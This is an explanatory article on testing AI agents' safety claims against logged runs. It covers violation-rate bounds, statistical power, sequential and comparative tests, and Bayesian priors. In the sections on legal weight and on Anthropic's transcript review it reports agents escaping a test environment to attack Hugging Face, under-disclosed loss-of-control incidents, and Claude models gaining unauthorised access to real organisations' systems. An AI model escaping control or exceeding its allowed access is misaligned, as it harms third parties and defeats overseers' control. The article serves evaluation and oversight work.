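# Checking AI Safety Claims Against Logged Behaviour: Statistical Methods and Their Limits

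## What checking a safety claim against logs involves

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and logs record these actions. Developers make safety claims about what their agents do not do, or rarely do. Checking a safety claim against logs means working out how far the logs support or contradict it.

The work has no settled name, and "forensic validation" is one of several labels. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, call it log analysis. They define a log as any record that an AI system generates in use, including the instructions it received, its replies and visible reasoning, its commands, timestamps and error codes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, use the same term more narrowly, for the study of agents during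 benchmark tests. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, prefer "auditing", which they treat as a statistical problem of monitoring constraint violations. Vadlamani and colleagues also borrow the term "post-deployment monitoring" from a report by the US standards agency NIST. "Model forensics" usually means a narrower inquiry into why a model did one particular thing.

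### One claim, from promise to conclusion

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent with the promise that "the agent never deletes files without approval". Before counting violations, a validator (the person or team, inside or outside the company, comparing the promise with the log) must define "deletes", "files" and "approval" more precisely. The validator must decide whether overwriting a file with an empty one counts as deleting it, and whether the promise covers a scratch file that the agent itself made a minute earlier. If the user typed "tidy up this folder", the validator must also decide whether she approved every deletion in it or none.

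The validator first rewrites the promise as a claimed property, a statement precise enough that recorded behaviour could contradict it. For example, the agent does not remove or empty any file that existed before it started work, unless the user has already agreed to the removal of that file or of the folder that holds it. Writing such a statement can be hard. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers, gives "use tools safely" as an example of a goal too partial and too dependent on context for the explicit requirements of classical software testing.

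The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, shows what can happen when people skip this step. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positive rates and called it discriminatory. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. The two sides could reach opposite verdicts on the same data because nobody had settled beforehand what "fair" required.

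Next the validator defines which events contradict the claimed property and so count as violations. This includes deciding how to treat unclear cases, such as when the user approves a deletion afterwards or the agent restores the file from a backup. If a permission block stops the command before it does anything, the agent has not violated "never deletes", but it would have violated "never tries to delete".

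The next step is to establish which runs the promise covers. A run is one recorded episode of the agent at work, from its instructions to its final output. A promise to customers presumably covers the version on sale, with its normal safeguards, but perhaps not an experimental version in the company's laboratory. If the developer has not specified which runs are covered, the validator has to choose and record the choice.

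Access to the log depends largely on who is asking. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a company's internal teams may see everything, while outside researchers can often only feed the system inputs and watch the outputs. Even a full log needs careful filtering. In a worked example about agents that refuse cybersecurity tasks, Dubois and colleagues first dropped empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts (the text records of single runs). That was sensible for studying refusals, but in a check for file deletion the same filter could remove the evidence, because an agent that deletes its own working folder may well crash before it finishes.

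A judge, which can be a human, a program or another AI model, must then label each run as containing a violation or not. A program that searches for the standard delete command will catch some violations but miss deletions made by other means. Dubois and colleagues had the same problem with refusals, where a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few, but the models often refused in other words. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a coding agent that deletes databases, a case very close to the invented one. They advise concentrating on making sure that the judge misses no real deletions, since such events are rare enough that a person can easily check every run it flags.

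After that, the comparison may take five minutes, but wording the conclusion should take longer. "In 1,000 customer runs of version 2.1 during October, the judge found no deletion without approval" describes only the log. Concluding from those 1,000 runs that "the agent never deletes files without approval" is overclaiming, because that statement covers every run the agent will ever make.

### Five kinds of claim

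"Never" is only one thing a developer might promise. The same agent could come with any of these claims, and they call for different evidence:

- It never happens. No run contains a deletion without approval.
- It happens at most at some rate, say in 1 run in 1,000. The validator needs a count of violations and a count of runs.
- It is rarer than a baseline, for instance rarer than among human engineers doing the same work. Now there are two logs, and the comparison is fair only if the tasks are alike and the same standard decides what counts as a violation in both.
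- It has not changed since the last version. This also takes two logs, and "not changed" needs a margin, because no two samples match exactly.
- It happens for a given reason. The developer admits to some deletions but says that the agent makes them only when it mistakes a user's file for its own scratch file.

Unlike the other claims, the claim about a reason cannot be settled by counting. Even if most of the bad deletions involve files with temporary-looking names, those names may simply be common in large, messy projects, where the agent goes wrong for other reasons. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Here the validator could rerun the same tasks with the files renamed and see whether the deletions stop.

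### The statistical vocabulary

Take the promise in its rate form, at most 1 run in 1,000. The null hypothesis is the statement that the validator assumes true for the sake of the test and then tries to reject. Here it can be the developer's own claim. Say the log holds 2,000 runs, so that the claim allows for about 2 violations, and the judge finds 6. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this bad if the null hypothesis were true. For 6 or more violations in 2,000 runs, at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, it comes to about 1.7%. By convention many researchers reject a null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 5%, so this claim fails. (The 1.7% is not the probability that the claim is true, though people often read it that way.)

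A confidence bound shows how high the violation rate could be, given what the log contains. Suppose there are 1,000 runs and no violations. The 95% upper bound is then about 0.3%, because an agent that violated the claim in 0.3% of its runs would still complete 1,000 runs without a violation about one time in twenty. The bound also depends on which runs the validator counts. If the agent deleted anything in only 40 of those runs, the other 960 provide no information about whether it asks for approval first. If the validator counts only the 40, the upper bound on the share that lack approval is about 7%.

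A test can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a finding that a claim fails when it actually holds. With a 5% threshold, an agent that violates at exactly the promised limit will fail by chance up to one time in twenty. A miss is a failure to catch a false claim. Suppose the old version made 2 violations in 1,000 runs and the new version made 4 in 1,000. If the true rate had not changed, at least 4 of those 6 violations would still fall in the new version about a third of the time. The validator therefore cannot reject "no change", even if the true rate has doubled. Judges also make both errors on individual runs, when they flag a deletion that the user had approved or pass one that she had not approved.

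The choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a developer claims that an agent commits violations in at most 1 in 1,000 runs, and the log contains 100 runs with no violations. If the null hypothesis is the developer's claim, the validator cannot reject it, and a careless summary will describe the log as "consistent with the claim". If the null hypothesis is that the rate is higher than 1 in 1,000, the validator cannot reject that either, since an agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete 100 runs without a violation about 90% of the time. Rejecting it at the 5% level takes roughly 3,000 runs without a violation. So 100 runs settle very little, and someone has to collect more. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) argues that those who put AI systems into the world should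 be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed.

### Why refuting is easier than confirming

A single violation refutes a claim that a system never does something, however many runs the log holds and however well the validator sampled them. The record must be genuine and the violation correctly labelled, but a person can usually check both by reading one transcript. This is why Kirgis and colleagues say that a safety analysis may need only a small number of identified incidents.

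No number of clean runs can prove that a violation never happens. At 95% confidence, a thousand clean runs are consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.3%, and a million with a rate of up to about 3 in a million. If customers start a million runs a week, that could still mean about three deleted files every week. More clean runs lower this bound but never bring it to zero, and the bound applies only to runs like those in the log.

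Rate claims are harder to refute than claims of "never", and easier to support. A single violation is little evidence against "at most 1 in 1,000", and a long enough log with no violations can support it. A developer who wants a promise that evidence could back would do better to state a rate, although "never" is easier to market.

### What "validation" means here

In forensic science, validation means showing that a method is fit for its purpose, independently of any particular case. Before using a new DNA technique, a laboratory tries it on samples from known sources and measures how often it gives a wrong answer.

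Validating a safety claim is closer to forensic casework than to forensic validation, which tests a method. The validator uses a method to examine a statement about an AI system. Mirto and colleagues use the word in this way when they ask what evidence justifies trust in a system's behaviour "over realistic trajectories and operating conditions". The forensic meaning still applies to the automated judge, which Dubois and colleagues call a scanner. By validating a scanner, they mean comparing its labels with labels known to be right. A validator can do this well and still reach a bad conclusion about the agent, for example because the log covers the wrong runs.

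### Why the claims now carry legal weight

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose advertised safety claims mislead consumers. Its case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, shows what evidence it expects. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text. Independent testing on general-purpose content found 53 percent, the National Law Review reported. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. The order binds only Workado, but the same standard applied to the file-deletion promise would require the advertiser to have the log before running the advertisement.

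In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into potential consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios cited an unnamed source who said the agency had asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents and safeguards (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Someone with all of these could compare the companies' public statements with the incidents.

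California has gone further and sued OpenAI, whose agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it also alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour, according to Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has ruled on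 any of this. Whether the two counts conflict depends on how incidents were defined and which months each count covers, and the same questions of definition arise for the deleted files.

California also has a statute aimed at frontier developers, SB 53. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its own safety framework. In the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Deleted files will rarely cause harm on that scale, so a promise like the invented one falls mostly under ordinary consumer law.

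### Five views of how logs should count

People who agree on all the steps above can still disagree about what a validator should do with the log. On the statistical view, the validator should turn the claim into a limit on the violation rate and test it on a sample of runs. Others would combine the log with earlier evidence, such as tests of previous versions, arguing that validators always know something about a new system beforehand. Still others would write the claimed property as an exact rule and have a program check every run against it, which gives a verdict on each run instead of an estimate. Advocates of adaptive audits want the validator to focus on where violations seem likely and update the conclusion as results arrive. Those who favour investigating individual incidents think that closely reconstructing one bad deletion, including why the agent made it, can be more useful than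 counting all of them.

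## The case for testing the claim as a violation rate

On the statistical view, a safety claim has no definite meaning until it includes a rate. "The agent rarely deletes files without approval" could describe an agent that does it in 1 run in 50 or in 1 run in 50,000, so nobody can use a log to refute it. Once the developer writes "in at most 1 run in 1,000", a validator can work out in advance how many runs the test needs and how many violations would be enough to reject the claim. People then have to argue about the standard before they know whose side the results will support.

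The developer also has to define the event that the rate counts and the unit it is counted over. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, gives an unusually complete example. Before the experiment, it sets the criterion that the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on false admissions, counted per physical component, must be at most 0.20. Twenty percent is a lenient limit, and the paper presents it only as a tolerance for that experiment. But the criterion specifies the event, the unit, the limit and the confidence level, and none of them should be changed because the result is disappointing.

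A violation rate can be hard to interpret when it counts prompts rather than responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a figure from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. However, Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of harmful responses, which can't be calculated from the published numbers.

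### What a clean log supports

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of containing a violation, independently of the other runs. (Related runs weaken all the arithmetic that follows, and real logs are full of them.) A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean log. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability has dropped to exactly 5%:

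(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the same formula for any confidence level, 1 − α^(1/n), as the zero-event case of a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

For n clean runs, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 300 clean runs it gives 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.994%.

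If the log contains violations, the validator looks for the rate at which that many violations *or fewer* would occur 5% of the time. In the shortcut, the 3 becomes 4.74 for one violation, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. The number of runs needed to support a claim rises accordingly:

| Claimed limit | No violations | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
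| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,740 | 6,290 | 7,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,960 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 77,500 |

The validator has to choose a cell of this table before starting. Suppose she plans 29,960 runs to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, finds one violation, and extends the test to 47,400 runs, passing the agent if she finds no more. An agent exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it could pass at either 29,960 or 47,400 runs.

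Hoeffding's inequality, one of the methods Zhang and Kang use in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, gives a looser bound but works for any score between 0 and 1, so a validator could apply it to graded severity as well as to yes-or-no violations. It is a poor choice for rare violations because, after 1,000 runs without a violation, their version gives an upper bound of about 4.3%, while the exact formula gives 0.3%.

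### Giving a good system a fair chance

Requiring zero violations fails many agents that meet the claimed limit. Suppose the limit is 1 violation in 1,000 runs, and an agent passes only if all 2,995 test runs are clean. An agent whose true rate is half the limit will fail about 78% of the time, and one whose true rate is a tenth of the limit will fail about a quarter of the time.

A test's power is the probability that it confirms a true claim, and it depends on how far the true rate is below the limit. To give the agent at half the limit a reasonable chance of passing, the validator could plan about 19,450 runs and allow up to 12 violations. That agent would then pass about 82% of the time, while an agent at the limit would still pass only 5% of the time. This plan requires more than six times as many runs.

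*KinyaMed* (2026) works through a similar example for a medical AI system whose rate of mistaking critical cases for routine ones must be below 1%. If the test finds no such mistakes, 368 cases are enough to support the claim. This is higher than 299 because the paper uses a two-sided interval, with 2.5% in each tail. But the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing rises as the true rate gets closer to the limit, from 720 at a true rate of 0.2% to 2,470 at 0.5%.

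Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, examined evaluations that reported that a model lacked some dangerous capability. They set the problem up as a one-sided test, in which evaluators may conclude that the capability is absent only if the data show that the model succeeds less often than a stated threshold. They also derived exact power curves, which plot the chance of reaching that conclusion against the model's true success rate. Several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluators had run too few trials to conclude that.

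When runs are independent, no test makes better use of them than counting violations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that no procedure is more likely to pass a system whose true violation rate is below the limit, whatever that rate is, if it uses at most n trials and has the same risk of passing a system at the limit. Strictly, the count test needs a random tie-break at the pass mark to use up its allowed risk exactly. Counting is enough because, once the validator knows how many violations there were, their order carries no further information about the rate.

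The validator can save runs on average, though, by stopping early when the result is already clear. Abraham Wald published the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. The validator picks two rates to tell apart, say 1 in 1,000 (unacceptable) and 1 in 10,000 (good). After each run, she divides the probability of the log so far at the good rate by its probability at the unacceptable rate. A clean run multiplies this ratio by about 1.0009, and a violation divides it by 10. With Wald's usual, slightly approximate stopping points for a 5% risk of passing a bad agent and 80% power, she passes the agent when the ratio reaches 16 and fails it when the ratio drops to about 0.21.

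If no violations occur, the likelihood ratio reaches 16 after about 3,080 runs. A fixed test with the same guarantees would take about 4,740. An agent that commits a violation in roughly the first 820 runs fails immediately, while a later violation means it needs about 2,560 more clean runs to pass. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the saving at up to 40% of trials on average when the capability really is absent. Bhardwaj (2026) reports a saving of 78% in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether agents have got worse after a change. The saving depends on how far the true rate lies from the rates under comparison, so neither figure necessarily applies to another claim. The validator must still fix the stopping points beforehand rather than stop whenever she likes.

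### An interval from Anthropic's transcript review

Developers rarely publish counts of both serious violations and runs, but Anthropic did in July 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic grouped the six runs into three incidents because four were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same organisation.

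Six violations in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 1 in 23,500, with an exact two-sided 95% interval from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800. This interval treats the six as independent, which makes it too narrow, because the four matching runs probably had a common cause, the exercise itself. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents, a rate of about 1 in 47,000, with an interval from 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,100.

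Either interval would be a reasonable basis for a rate claim if the count were right and the runs were the relevant ones. In September Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no other case of similar or worse severity.

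Dividing 7 by 481 million gives about 1 in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than July's. The drop came from adding transcripts, not from a 3,000-fold improvement in the models' safety. Most of the added transcripts presumably came from runs with no live internet connection and no instruction to attack anything, so Claude had little opportunity to break into a real company. BTW Media had already warned against turning the July figures into a precise percentage, because the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration, date and opportunity.

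Anthropic was investigating incidents and had not promised any particular rate, so nobody had settled which runs should count. For a claim such as "Claude does not attack real systems when a test environment leaks", the right denominator is the number of runs in which the environment did leak. That number is probably far below 141,006, which would make the rate higher.

### Comparing two versions

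The claim that a new version is safer than the old one needs a different test. Suppose the old version committed 8 violations in 1,000 runs and the new one committed 2 in 1,000, an apparent improvement of 75%. The validator can use Fisher's exact test to calculate how often chance would split a total of 10 violations this unevenly between two logs of equal size if both versions had the same violation rate. The new version would have two or fewer violations about 5.4% of the time. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this, giving a p-value of about 0.11. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the improvement could be luck. If the same rates held over 2,000 runs each, with 16 violations against 4, the p-value would fall to about 0.012.

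Smaller improvements take many more runs to detect. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 runs of each version, even with a one-sided test. Kaur applied this standard to eight widely used safety test suites and found power between 14.9% and 59.3%. These percentages are based on the size of each suite and an assumed harm rate, not the quality of the questions, and one suite, XSTest, tests for excessive refusal rather than harm. Still, a developer who runs a suite of this size on two models and announces that harmful answers have halved is usually claiming more than the results can support.

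Running both versions on the same tasks can help a great deal. The validator can then use McNemar's test, which compares only the tasks where the two versions had different outcomes. With the same totals as before, 8 violations for the old version and 2 for the new, on 1,000 shared tasks, the result depends on where the violations occurred. If the new version's 2 violations were on tasks where the old version also went wrong, then 6 tasks got better and none got worse. Six fair coins all land the same way about 3% of the time, so the p-value is 0.03 and the improvement passes. If the new version's violations were instead on 2 tasks that the old version handled correctly, then 8 tasks got better and 2 got worse, and the p-value is again 0.11. A validator who has only the totals cannot tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to keep task identifiers in the log.

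Runs are sometimes the wrong unit, because an agent that works for 34 hours has more opportunities to do damage than one that answers a question and stops. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. The validator can instead count violations per hour and model the count with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady rate and allows several in one run. With no violations in T hours, the 95% upper bound is again about 3/T. To compare logs of different lengths, the validator divides the expected violations in proportion to the hours. Suppose the old version had 9 violations in 10,000 hours and the new one had 1 in 5,000. If the rates were equal, each of the 10 violations would have a one-in-three chance of falling in the new version's hours, and 1 or fewer would fall there about 10% of the time.

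The claim that a new version is *no worse* needs more care, because it is easy to design a test that finds no difference. In the earlier example, the old version had 2 violations in 1,000 runs and the new one had 4 in 1,000. An exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the ratio of the new rate to the old is about 15, so the new version could be committing violations about 15 times as often.

In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least some margin, and the developer has to supply enough data to reject it. If the margin is a doubling and both versions have a true rate of 2 in 1,000, the developer needs about 13,000 runs per version, or about 26 violations in each log, for an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis. Someone also has to justify the margin, since a limit of twice as many deleted files may be tolerable for an agent that organizes holiday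 photos but unacceptable for one that manages hospital records.

Many comparisons will end without an answer. Bhardwaj's framework allows for this by returning "inconclusive", rather than "pass" or "fail", when there are too few runs to separate a real change from noise. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate already takes about 100 trials per scenario. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, a suite of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 each time the developer changed something, so teams run fewer trials.

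### The objection from rare catastrophes

The main objection to testing a claim as a violation rate is that nobody can collect enough runs to rule out the failures people fear most. Developers of self-driving cars have faced the same problem. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), starts from the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, developers would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

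That was the optimistic case, since even a good fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles of driving to have a 50% chance of showing it, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. The same fleet would need around 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

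*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and others had relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is fair for small counts, but it doesn't help the developers, because the 275 million figure comes from the exact binomial formula, and the 5 billion miles would include about 43 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to be reasonably close.

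Later evidence gives more support to the use of rates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Using exact Poisson intervals for its rates, it reports 0.01 crashes per million miles involving serious injury or death, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable roads. That is about 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures are Waymo's own, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that also found a large difference, 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, over about 50 million miles.

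Rates did eventually answer much of the question, mostly because Waymo could measure injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock had foreseen this, calculating that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show an injury rate as low as that of human drivers. A validator of AI agents could likewise test the rate of all unapproved deletions instead of waiting for one that wipes out a company. But this works only if the common failure predicts the rare one. Kaur compares it to medicine, where a substitute measure such as blood pressure is useful only if it predicts the outcome doctors care about. Nobody has shown that an agent that rarely deletes a stray file will also rarely do something catastrophic.

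Software is also easier to test than cars because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At $5 to $15 a run, the 29,960 clean runs needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 would cost between $150,000 and $450,000, which a large developer can afford. A limit of 1 in 1 million would cost $15 million to $45 million. Logs from paying customers cost almost nothing extra and soon reach such numbers, but they accumulate only after release. Waymo's miles also came from carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock's objection was about proving safety before the public is exposed. Waiting for customer logs is inadequate when a failure could kill thousands of people.

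Kaur defends statistical testing against people who call safety benchmarks worthless, but concedes that they are right about the rarest harms and tries to specify how rare those harms must be. Suppose evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent trials, and they want a clean result to at least double the odds that the harm rate is half of some feared level rather than the full level. This is possible only if the feared level is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For anything rarer, Kaur thinks evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

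The boundary can move if the test is better at provoking the failure. Kaur gives the example of a campaign by skilled attackers that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is as informative as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark aimed at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Both percentages are invented, though, and real values are hard to obtain. To estimate the 90%, evaluators need a model they know to be unsafe, and few developers report having tried their attacks on one. A validator with only an ordinary customer log can't use this method, because most customers are not trying to make the agent fail.

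Even where it can't certify anything, the arithmetic is a quick way to catch an inflated claim. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, recommends assuming the best possible conditions, with nothing changing and every mile relevant, and checking whether the claim would hold even then. In the writer's experience, many published safety claims would not. But he thinks Kalra and Paddock posed the question unrealistically, as if the miles were all that anyone knew about a car. No company would put a vehicle on the road without prior grounds for confidence in it, so he and his colleagues prefer to calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence.

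## The case for combining logs with prior evidence

The developer of an AI agent usually has some reason to think it safe before the first customer uses it. Engineers have tested it, earlier versions have run for months, and a small program may block the most dangerous commands. A test of the violation rate ignores all of this evidence. Researchers in software reliability have argued since the early 1990s that a validator who relies on the log alone can never support the strongest safety claims, because no log is long enough. They recommend using Bayesian statistics to combine the log with everything else the validator knows.

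### Updating a belief with clean runs

A Bayesian validator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible violation rates that reflects her beliefs before she opens the log. To get the posterior, her updated distribution, she multiplies the prior plausibility of each rate by the probability of the log at that rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the violation rate is p, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is close to 1 for low rates and close to 0 for high ones, so a clean log shifts her belief toward low rates.

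The usual prior for a violation rate is a Beta distribution. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape, and its height at rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Updating this prior with logged runs adds 1 to a for each violation and 1 to b for each clean run.

Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 300 clean runs it becomes Beta(1, 301), which puts 95% of the probability below a rate of 0.99%. The zero-violation formula gives almost the same upper bound, but that classical bound means that an agent with a 1% rate would seldom produce such a log. The Bayesian bound means that the rate is below 0.99% with 95% probability, if the flat prior was reasonable. Most people want this second kind of statement, which requires a prior.

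Under the same posterior, the probability that the next 300 runs will all be clean is 301/601, or about 50%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent rule for software that runs continuously. If the observer starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, a program that has worked for t hours without failing has an even chance of working for another t hours.

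A validator can count evidence from an earlier version in the same way. Suppose the old version completed 1,000 clean runs. If she treats them as runs of the new version, 300 more clean runs bring her to Beta(1, 1301), and her upper bound drops to 0.23%. If she counts each old run as a tenth of a new one, the bound is 0.74%. She can't determine the right discount from either log. Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and the comparison is no easier for a retrained language model.

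### Why testing alone runs out

Littlewood and Strigini were worried about requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for airliner systems. By their even-chance rule, an observer with no other evidence would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of running for another billion hours without failure.

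Even testing many copies at once can be too slow to reveal rare failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Engineers testing a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs much faster in testing than in service. If a system receives one input a month in service and ten a second in testing, the expected wait is 16 days. A popular coding agent is in the opposite position, since its customers may start more runs in a day than its testers managed in a month.

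Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make the approach work either, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command-and-control system in which total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

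So the validator needs other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds. One is the development method's track record. If we start with no knowledge of a method and it then succeeds in all n of its uses, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is encouraging but far below what an airliner needs. Another kind is a mathematical proof that a program matches its formal description, though the description may be wrong about the world. A third is that the program is a small improvement to a trusted design. This works well for machinery, but a software fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed.

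Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all this evidence with a long clean test would support only somewhat stronger claims than any part of it could alone, and they did not expect it to establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion. They also suggested designing systems so that nobody has to trust the software that far. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, never let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate backups.

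### A prior that does too much

Suppose the validator now believes there is a 50% chance that the agent's violation rate is exactly zero, and she spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. The log contains the same 300 clean runs.

A perfect agent was certain to produce this log. For an imperfect one, averaged over all those rates, the probability was 1/301. Her belief in perfect safety therefore becomes

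0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/301) = 301/302, or 99.7%.

The probability that the next 300 runs are clean rises to 99.8%, when the flat prior made it a coin toss.

How she spread the other half of her prior matters as much as the 50% she gave to perfect safety. An even spread implies that an imperfect agent has a 50% chance of deleting files without approval in most of its runs. Hardly anyone believed in such an agent to begin with, but the log rules it out, which raises the probability of perfect safety. If she spreads the other half over rates from 0 to 1% instead, the same log brings her belief in perfect safety to only 76%, and a spread from 0 to 0.1% brings it to only 54%.

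Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that a seemingly pessimistic prior can produce optimistic conclusions. A developer could therefore overclaim while appearing modest, by conceding that an agent might perform very badly if it is imperfect.

### Taking the worst case over the rest

Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that any expert can specify a complete prior distribution. Weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they soon find out whether they were right. Experts on critical software see few products and seldom learn the true failure rate of any of them.

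Researchers at City University London developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the expert to state only the part of the prior that she can defend. The method then gives the worst result across all priors that agree with that part.

Take the 300 clean runs again, and suppose the validator will defend the 50% chance of perfect safety and nothing more. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior puts the whole of the other half on a single rate, q. The probability that the next 300 runs are clean is then

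(0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)^600) / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)^300).

The log all but rules out a high q, and if q is tiny, the next 300 runs will almost certainly be clean. The worst value lies in between, at about 1 in 340, where the formula gives an 83% chance of another clean 300. The validator can therefore promise at least that chance, however the other half of her prior probability is spread. If she had defended only a 10% chance of perfect safety, the guarantee would be 48%.

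The validator's guaranteed belief in perfect safety, however, is still 50% after the log, because an agent that goes wrong once in a trillion runs would leave the same log as a perfect one, and she has not ruled such an agent out. The 99.7% came entirely from assumptions she could not defend about the half of her prior belief that covered imperfect agents.

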